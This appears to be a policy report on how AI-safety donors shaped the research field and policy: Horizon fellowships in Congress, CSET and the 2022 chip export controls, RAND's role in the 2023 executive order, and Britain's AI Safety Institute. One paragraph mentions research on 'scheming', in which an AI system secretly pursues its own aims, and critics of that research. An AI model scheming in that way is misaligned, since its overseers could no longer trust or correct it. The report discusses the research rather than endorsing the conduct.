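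Even if the true share is twice as high, most of the recent growth has come from people whom the donors do not pay. Some of them surely took up the subject because it was fashionable, but others had their own reasons to worry. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, built his career on university posts, public grants and a Google salary, then left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Ahmed also describes people who were sceptical until they saw what ChatGPT could do. The share of safety papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, about when research begun after ChatGPT's release would have appeared.

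Companies and governments now also pay for much of the work. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic helped write many of the safety papers, and Britain's AI Security Institute had about 75 people working on AI safety in 2025.

This money is not entirely independent of the donors. According to Ahmed, philanthropists helped set up a $20 million pool for safety research at the US National Science Foundation. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk, so this recruitment has probably done more harm than good. Asya replies that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for the wider concern about catastrophe, and that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them. Another commenter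 reports that eight times as many MATS alumni work in safety jobs as in jobs making AI more capable.

Something like this field would probably exist in 2026 even without the donors, because the release of ChatGPT would have prompted it. The field owed more to them in 2019, when few others would pay for the work. Their funding had a large effect on its timing and content, because trained people already had a vocabulary and a list of proposals when companies and governments suddenly wanted advice.

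The field is still small. Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The count of 1,100 would fill about three planes. It covers only organisations visibly devoted to safety, plus a few company teams, so it misses many university researchers and several Chinese groups. But it includes bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, much of whose work is unrelated to catastrophe. A similar count in 2022 came to about 400 people.

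### The price of building outside universities

Because universities were slow to take an interest, much of the field developed in non-profits, in companies and on web forums. Transformer argues that this has made the field insular. Funders and researchers work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and often live together or date each other. A mistaken idea can spread widely in such a group before it reaches anyone with a reason to doubt it.

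Transformer's main example concerns "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Some researchers compare studies of scheming to the attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who badly wanted to find language read too much into the apes' behavior. These critics take the risk seriously and want better experiments. They note that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that superintelligent AI might arrive soon.

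Insularity can also affect which topics researchers choose. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, more than any other topic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the enthusiasm for one branch of it is misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to that branch keep reinventing existing methods. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability themselves, attributed its appeal to academics partly to students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

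The usual reply is that peer review is too slow. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Reviewing in computer science is also often poor, and most of machine learning now relies on papers that haven't been formally reviewed. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and companies have become wary of publishing anything that makes them look bad. A non-profit with a sympathetic donor may be the freest place left to do this work. Transformer gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, but it has still criticised the field.

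Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but not to avoid outsiders altogether. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Other common answers were that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers and that they were too busy. None of these answers would reassure a sceptic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose how they had tried to find flaws in their own results, so that outsiders could check the work. This would take some time, but far less than three months.

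## Fellowships that place staff in Congress and government agencies

Donors also pay for AI specialists to work inside the US government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that grew out of a project at Open Philanthropy, runs the best-known programme. It funds people who know about AI or biotechnology to spend up to two years in a congressional office, a federal agency or a Washington think tank. The first class, in 2022, had 15 fellows. The programme had more than 85 fellows and alumni when it advertised for its 2026 class, according to Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. A year later it had more than 100, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

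A fellow in a senator's office may help write the senator's bill, while a grant-funded researcher can only hope that the staff will read her paper. Some critics therefore call these fellowships a conflict of interest. Nobody has publicly shown that a Horizon fellow changed a law, but weak disclosure rules make it hard to find out.

### From applicant to government employee

In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, was hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. Some applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Zwetsloot recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire a policy expert and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot had never run a non-profit, so Open Philanthropy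 agreed to host a trial. After one round, the fellowship became an independent organisation.

For that trial, Open Philanthropy sought people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and similar technologies, and described managing those impacts as one of its top priorities. Applicants had to send an essay and a statement of motivation. Open Philanthropy selected by subject rather than by opinion, and the fellows' backgrounds varied. According to the biographies it published, three of the 15 had worked at institutes that study existential or long-term risk. Another had been researching algorithmic fairness, and one had organised for Data for Black Lives, both interests more typical of AI ethics.

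Fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They learn who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if the fellow and the host both want it. In the first class, ten fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate.

Horizon then funds the placement, so the host gets a full-time expert almost for free. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't later accept a government salary, and the aim is for fellows to stay.

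Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review by a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that every Horizon fellow had found a host and that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. Horizon had placed just over 50 people by then. But if Horizon picks people who already want a career in government, many of them might have entered it anyway. The fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed said that the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers, and it reported no measure of the effect on policy.

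There is better evidence that the hosts would not otherwise have had a fellow. When Open Philanthropy was planning its fellowship, it noted that 100 congressional offices had recently competed for 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs a much older programme. An office that takes a Horizon fellow is therefore probably gaining an expert rather than replacing one fellow with another.

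### Who pays for Horizon

The Washington Examiner's 2025 investigation *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy. This is almost certainly the $2,869,940 that Open Philanthropy recorded in January 2022 for the first class of its own fellowship, or about $191,000 per fellow, including running costs. Open Philanthropy made separate grants to launch Horizon as an independent body.

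The largest known gift to Horizon is $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. But Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, lists total revenue of only $4.4 million for that year. Horizon may have counted the gift as income in 2022, when Good Ventures promised it, and received the cash later. That would fit the rest of the filing, which shows that Horizon had assets of $11.9 million at the end of 2023 and took in only about $140,000 more than it spent that year. It must therefore have had most of those assets when the year began.

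Horizon has many donors, as it tells journalists, but a few of them supply most of the money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which also draws on tax filings, finds $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave 39% of this. Another $14 million, nearly half, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whom the filings don't name. Moskovitz and Tuna's share is therefore at least 39%, but outsiders can't tell how much higher it might be.

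### What the law allows

Press accounts usually cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for all these placements. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and the Washington Examiner both write that the act lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and the executive branch. They are right about the executive branch but, judging by the act's wording, probably wrong about Congress.

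The act lets the head of a "Federal agency" take in an employee of an outside organisation for up to two years, and extend the stay by up to two more. A non-profit qualifies if one of its main functions is to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments or universities. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines federal agencies to include executive agencies, military departments, courts and several legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but it names no House or Senate office. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, though a senator's personal staff doesn't seem very similar to the Library of Congress.

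The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) allows an outside body to sponsor a fellow if the programme is mainly for the fellow's education, which the supervising senator decides. The House Ethics Committee applies a similar test and adds that the arrangement must not give special interests an undue advantage. These fellowships are common. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programmes for geologists, veterans and specialists in ageing.

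Horizon's fellowship may not meet the educational test. Its fellows surely learn a lot, but Horizon promotes the programme largely as a way to give policymakers expertise they lack. If the senator's office is the main beneficiary, the fellowship fails the test as the committees wrote it. The same is probably true of many other programmes, and nobody seems to enforce the rule strictly.

Both chambers also have rules on conflicts of interest, according to *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). A Senate fellow may not work on issues related to the interests of the "company or industry" that provides the funding, and must avoid even the appearance of a conflict. In the House, a fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly.

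The chambers differ most in their disclosure rules. Senate offices must report who pays a fellow and how much, while the House required no such reports. POGO examined all 2,014 Senate forms on public file in April 2016 and found that about 27% did not name the source of the pay. That share fell to about 14% among 442 forms from the next two years. These figures leave out offices that filed nothing.

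### What Politico found

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, run an inquiry into how to regulate AI, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue, according to Lazzaro's account of the report. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted licences for AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two of the committees shaping AI rules.

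This is strong evidence of access. Lazzaro went further and wrote that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", but a list of placements can't show that. The offices most involved in AI also had the most reason to want an AI fellow, so fellows would likely be concentrated there even if they had no effect.

Senator Heinrich's first fellow was Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia. Katz joined the office in 2022 to help with technology, energy and the Senate's AI Caucus. Heinrich had helped found the caucus in 2019, so his interest in AI predates Katz, but Katz might still have influenced what the senator wanted to do about AI. Finding out would require comparing Heinrich's proposals with Katz's advice, which neither man has published.

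The critics quoted in Politico feared mainly that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Zwetsloot replied in the Chronicle that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and gave examples that included auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. One fellow had helped to run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks. These examples show that some fellows work on other issues, but not what the fellows in Schumer's circle were doing.

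### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

By 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. This split suggests that Horizon is not a Democratic operation, though a donor seeking influence would also have good reason to place fellows with both parties.

The Examiner's main example is Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, Banks's office worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, to draft letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Later, in August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced chips to American customers before foreign ones. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out.

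Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, so the bill suited a cause that Horizon's largest known donor supports. But there is no direct evidence that the fellow helped to shape it, and Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked. Even if the fellow did help, Banks could easily have introduced the bill anyway, because many national security hawks also want to keep advanced chips from China.

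The Examiner also found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention export controls. One had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. These profiles are closer to direct evidence because they describe what the fellows did. However, export controls are a large part of both bodies' work, and almost anyone who took a technology job at either would have worked on them.

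### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, argued that fellows should not work on policies that their funder has an interest in, the Examiner reports. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write laws about itself.

The charge is clearest when the sponsor stands to make money. For example, POGO found that the contractor running Oak Ridge National Laboratory had kept at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. In 2015 Alexander became chairman of the subcommittee that sets the laboratory's budget and led an effort to exempt such laboratories from a law on wasteful computer spending. At the time, the contractor was paying a fellow in his office a $168,000 salary.

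Horizon's case is different because its funder, Good Ventures, is a charitable foundation and not part of the AI industry, except insofar as its donors own shares in AI companies. The Senate's ban on working for the interests of a "company or industry" doesn't obviously cover a donor with a strong opinion, though the rule against the appearance of a conflict might. A voter could reasonably care about donors' opinions as well as industry interests. A donor who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone has at least as strong a motive to influence the law as a contractor who wants to keep a budget.

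In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. His letter to the commerce secretary, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, asked who had done the work required by President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and by April they had finished those due within 180 days after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that agencies had used outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and he requested each person's name, duties and written agreement.

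The numbers are weak evidence. Cruz acknowledged in his letter that agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees more work. He then described fellows funded by Moskovitz as a case of "large AI technology companies" shaping policy from the inside, which conflates a philanthropist with an industry, much as Stretton did.

Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better supported. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that the Office of Personnel Management "does not know how often the program is being used". With an official list, no one would have had to trust Horizon or Cruz on the number of fellows. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that in September 2024 Cruz similarly asked RAND, a research organisation that had advised on the executive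 order, to identify any fellows who had worked for the government.

Cruz does seem to agree with Horizon that the government lacks expertise. Founders Pledge quotes him saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. An anonymous person close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Such a source is weak, but some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

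This is a good answer to the claim that donors tell fellows what to say, and no report has included an email or draft in which a donor did so. It is a weaker answer to concerns about how fellows are selected. Horizon decides which experts a senator's office gets to meet, and it could affect policy by supplying many people who find AI risk interesting and few who find it boring. The dissenting essays suggest that Horizon doesn't choose fellows for agreement, but they are little evidence of what the typical fellow thinks. A survey of fellows' views before they started would help, especially if it included applicants Horizon turned down.

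### How to test for an effect

In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu measured the effect of a similar donor-funded programme on federal judges. From 1976, the legal scholar Henry Manne ran a course in economics for the judges, with money from companies and conservative foundations. It lasted about two weeks, and almost half of all federal judges eventually attended.

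Judges who sign up for an economics course may already be more sympathetic to business than those who don't, so the study compared each attending judge's decisions before and after the course. It then subtracted the change over the same years among judges who had not attended. Suppose a judge rules against regulators in 40% of cases before the course and 50% afterwards, while the other judges go from 40% to 44%. The estimated effect of the course is then six percentage points instead of ten. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so judges can't just pick cases that suit a new way of thinking after the course.

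Ash, Chen and Naidu used published opinions from the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They ruled more conservatively in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer prison sentences. The main weakness is that judges chose when to attend. A judge might have signed up because their views were already shifting, in which case the change would have happened without the course.

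The study makes it more believable that donors can change government decisions without giving anyone orders. It doesn't show how large an AI fellow's effect would be, because Manne taught the people who made the decisions, whereas a fellow is a fairly junior adviser whose advice may never be followed.

Nobody has published a comparable study of AI fellows, and one would be hard to do. A fellow's name doesn't appear on a bill the way a judge's appears on hundreds of rulings. Fellows and offices also choose each other, while cases are assigned to judges at random. Researchers would also struggle to make a complete list of fellows, because the Senate's forms have gaps and the House has no forms.

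The numbers are also small. Suppose six of the 15 congressional offices in the Examiner's count introduced a bill on AI exports, compared with three of 15 similar offices that had no fellow. If those nine offices would have introduced a bill regardless, assigning fellows at random to 15 of the 30 offices would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 43% of the time.

A larger programme could avoid most of these problems. If more offices want fellows than Horizon can supply, as happened with the older science fellowships, Horizon could use a lottery to place each fellow in one of the offices they would be equally happy to join. After several years, researchers could compare the bills, letters and hearing questions from offices that won a fellow with those from offices that lost. Horizon would have to give up some control over its placements, and the results might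 show that its fellows make no difference or that its critics are right.

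## Funded think tanks and government advisers in Washington and London

Most AI fellows are fairly junior, but donors have also funded think tanks whose senior staff went on to advise a president. Critics trace three decisions to such people: the American limits on chip sales to China in 2022, President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, and Britain's AI summit and safety institute of the same year. Each account links a grant to the people it supported, and those people to a government decision. A link is documented if records or participants confirm it, plausible if the people and dates fit but other explanations do too, and assumed if nobody has offered much evidence for it.

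### Export controls on chips

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a page about the first grant, explains why the funder trusted CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run the research arm of the US intelligence agencies and worked in global health. He was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and shared the funder's interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. One of CSET's goals was to prepare people for key roles in policymaking.

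At CSET, which had received the grant, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that all three, along with Matheny, had joined the Biden administration by 2021.

Drawing on records that emerged in April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and asked him to help craft AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. His White House work was therefore funded by taxpayers, unlike that of Horizon fellows, who are paid by donors.

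Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts. The records show who hired Buchanan and who paid, but they don't contradict him or show that a donor told him what to do.

The controls came out on 7 October 2022 and restricted sales to China of high-performance chips, especially those for AI, and of the equipment for making them. Officials would normally refuse any application for a licence. The rules also applied to chips made outside the United States, through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology.

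Several people have been called architects of this policy. The Examiner quotes Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects", and former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was one. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, used the term for Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who had never worked at CSET. Buchanan and Chhabra both came from CSET, so its influence on the design of the controls is also documented.

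The case for crediting the donors with the whole policy is much weaker, because much of it was in place before CSET's staff entered government. Trump's first administration put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. Huawei's suppliers avoided the restrictions by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking machines.

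Congress had also set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended export controls in 2021. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considers the commission and CSET the two most influential bodies outside government on export controls. The two overlapped a little, since Matheny was a commissioner. But Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, recalls that it was the Trump administration that had shown "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

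Biden's instructions mattered too. He told his staff to keep the controls narrow but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more broadly. Chinese military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 then made officials feel they had to act quickly. After the controls came out, Republicans in Congress mostly complained that they were too weak. National security hawks had reasons to support such measures that did not depend on fears of runaway AI.

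CSET probably had its greatest effect on the design of the policy. Trump's measures had mainly targeted individual companies, while the 2022 rules restricted the supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. Without the think tank, the United States would very likely still have imposed some controls on Chinese chipmaking, perhaps later or with different limits. It is plausible that the grants changed the controls in this way, but the claim that they caused the United States to have controls at all is an assumption.

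Open Philanthropy's earlier statements make it harder to argue that it ordered this policy. On a 2019 page, it complained that national security officials were too focused on technological superiority, and warned that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. Three years later, Sullivan said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China. Some people who worry about AI support chip controls because they think a lead gives the leader time to be careful, but the policy's stated aim still sounds a lot like what Open Philanthropy had warned against.

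In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the "diffusion" rule, which Biden's officials had rushed out in their last days to control AI chip sales worldwide. Earlier restrictions on China survived in weakened form. The Examiner conflates the two when it writes that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded" the rule restricting chip exports. In August 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip called the H20, which his own administration had banned, in return for 15% of the revenue. By then he had also closed the White House directorate that had helped design the controls, and the bureau that runs them had lost at least 30% of its licensing and policy staff.

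### The 2023 executive order

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 to head RAND, a much older research organisation that gets most of its money from government contracts. Open Philanthropy continued its support there, giving RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, according to a letter Ted Cruz sent Matheny in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI, among other subjects. Safety donors cared most about Section 4. Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) notes that this section directed the Commerce Department to set up reporting requirements for companies developing the most powerful models. Companies would have to tell the government about their training runs and share the results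 of their safety tests.

The order set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations for most models, and lower for models trained mainly on biological data. An Nvidia H100, one of the chips that the United States had stopped selling to China, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that during a long training run. With 30,000 of them, reaching the threshold would take

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

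or a little over three months. Very few companies could have afforded this in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, is about a fifth of the threshold, so on the day Biden signed the order the rule probably applied to no existing model. It was a tripwire for future ones.

RAND's involvement is documented, but accounts of its extent differ. Cruz's letter notes that Matheny acknowledged, days before the signing, that RAND had helped the White House with the draft. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4.

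Matheny also told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, the Washington Examiner reported. The remark is more credible than a public boast because he made it privately. But the head of a research organisation has an incentive to tell staff that their work matters, and "informed" could mean anything from writing a clause to sending a briefing paper.

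Cruz also argues that the order contains all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress on 19 September. But Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when RAND was already talking to the White House, so the match doesn't establish whether the ideas came from him. He may have put them into the order, or he may have recommended to Congress what he already knew the White House was planning.

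Others besides RAND were also asking for oversight of large models. Sam Altman had asked senators for a licensing system that May. It is plausible that RAND influenced the details of the reporting rule, and that Open Philanthropy's grants gave it more staff to do so. The claim that the rule would not have existed without the grants is an assumption.

RAND's closeness to government worried people in both parties. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. Politico had identified RAND as a likely recipient. The members complained that NIST had not explained how it would choose its partners, and that much AI safety research cited itself and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts. Their concern was sensible because NIST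 was about to write standards for the companies that such research concerned.

Cruz's letter is less careful. It wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and it spends several pages on a theory that the order was really about censoring speech. Cruz's request that RAND explain in detail what it had done was reasonable, though he made it almost a year after the order was signed.

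Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, and David Sacks was soon helping to write its replacement. The reporting rule had lasted less than 15 months. Advisers can achieve a lot quickly through a president's orders, but the next president can revoke those orders just as quickly.

The institute NIST set up to test AI models proved more durable. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026). Even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

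In June 2026, Trump issued two directives on AI, which *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes as a turn towards caution. One called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models before release. The framework is similar in purpose to the rule he had scrapped. Three months later, his officials were attacking effective altruism by name, so they were unlikely to credit its donors with the change. The growing power of the models is a better explanation, although it may have helped that the government already had an institute with people who knew how to test them.

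### Who attended the Senate's AI forums

While the White House was drafting its order, Chuck Schumer was holding nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. His co-hosts, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy. If these fellows or their funder had controlled the guest list, the choice of guests should reflect it.

The US Senate's AI Insight Forums had 165 guests in total, according to Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*. The first forum had 22, and about 60% were public figures from well-known technology companies, such as Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Senator Elizabeth Warren called that forum "an opportunity for them to lobby Congress without anybody to push back", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. Later guest lists were more varied. By the end of the sixth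 forum, 44 of the 108 guests had come from industry, nearly 40 from civil society, including unions and think tanks, and 14 from universities, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

Miller also lists the 143 guests at the other eight forums by name and affiliation. Six of them worked at non-profits or research centres that safety donors largely paid for or that grew out of effective altruism:

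| Guest | Affiliation | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Future of Life Institute | Innovation |
| Mackenzie Arnold | Legal Priorities Project | Privacy and liability |
| Malo Bourgon | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Doomsday scenarios |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Doomsday scenarios |
| Huey-Meei Chang | CSET | Doomsday scenarios |
| Anna Puglisi | CSET | National security |

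That is about 4% of the guests. The figure would be higher if the definition covered any organisation that had taken safety donors' money. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI both attended the doomsday session. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Two more guests had posts at the Center for a New American Security, and Open Philanthropy once paid to publicise one of that think tank's reports. Adding only these four guests brings the figure to 7%. Andreessen Horowitz, a single investment firm, sent two people.

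The subjects of the forums are better evidence of influence than the guest lists. One session was devoted to "doomsday scenarios", and Schumer opened it by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. The term comes from the online communities where AI safety developed, and some attendees found it surreal to hear it in the Senate. Russell noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. A sceptic could raise a milder form of this objection against Russell, whose research centre opened with Open Philanthropy's money, though he was worried about AI before he received it.

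Access and attention did not lead to a law. Schumer had promised comprehensive legislation within months, but none had passed by the time his party lost the Senate in November 2024.

### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

Britain moved faster than the United States in 2023, and its government paid for the work itself. TIME reports that in the spring Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, helped design a body modelled on the country's Vaccine Taskforce. The Frontier AI Taskforce started in June with £100 million of public money. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had published an essay in the Financial Times that April warning against a race to "God-like AI", so Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, must have known his views.

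The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, accused the Taskforce of being "riddled with conflicts of interest" and said that its members included several adherents of effective altruism. The accusation concerns people's beliefs and acquaintances, which are not the same as a grant, and an effective altruist on a government salary is not a donor's employee. The link between the Taskforce's leaders and safety donors' money is assumed.

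Its advisory board doesn't look like a donor's creation either. Computer Weekly reported that it included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, along with the deputy national security adviser for intelligence and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Another member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a practising family doctor. Clifford was the board's vice-chair, and the UK government presented his many roles as proof of good coordination, though a critic might say they gave one person a lot of influence.

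A connection with the donors is easier to see among the Taskforce's researchers. Hogarth boasted that he had hired a team of them in 11 weeks, according to BusinessCloud. That is too little time to train specialists, so he had to recruit people who already knew the subject, and by 2023 donors had spent years paying for their courses, fellowships and research posts. Sunak might have had the same plan without the donors, but their funding plausibly made the Taskforce easier to staff and let it start work sooner.

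In the autumn, the government also dismissed an independent board of eight experts who had once been expected to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* links the dismissal to the period when Sunak was focusing on what critics called headline-grabbing existential concerns. It is plausible at best that this focus caused the dismissal, because the two bodies had different jobs and governments close advisory boards for many reasons, though the timing fits the view that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

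The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Beforehand, Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* noted complaints about its narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus", but gave Sunak credit for trying. Afterwards, Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* said Sunak could point to some successes, including the attendance of Kamala Harris, then US vice president, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

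Sunak's advisers could set the agenda but could not decide what the guests said about it. When asked at Bletchley about AI's threats, Harris said misinformation and disinformation endangered democracy. Hogarth had written about a different threat, the loss of control.

At the summit, Britain turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth in charge (IET, *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*). Less than a week later, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford in public about the event (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). RAND's part in Biden's order got much less scrutiny at the time.

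Sunak lost the July 2024 election and later became a paid adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, gave him its advice on the appointment in a September 2025 letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Because he took the job after leaving office, it is poor evidence of his motives in 2023.

The Labour government that replaced Sunak's kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. On 30 November 2026, a later Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham's call closely resembled the concerns of 2023, but by late 2026 the heads of the AI companies were themselves asking for slower development,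 so he had little need for Sunak's former advisers to suggest the subject.

### Why the cases fit selection

The three chains are strong in different places.

| Link | Chip controls | Executive order | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety donors paid the organisation | Documented | Documented | No, taxpayers did |
| Its people contributed to the policy | Documented | Documented, but the extent is disputed | Documented |
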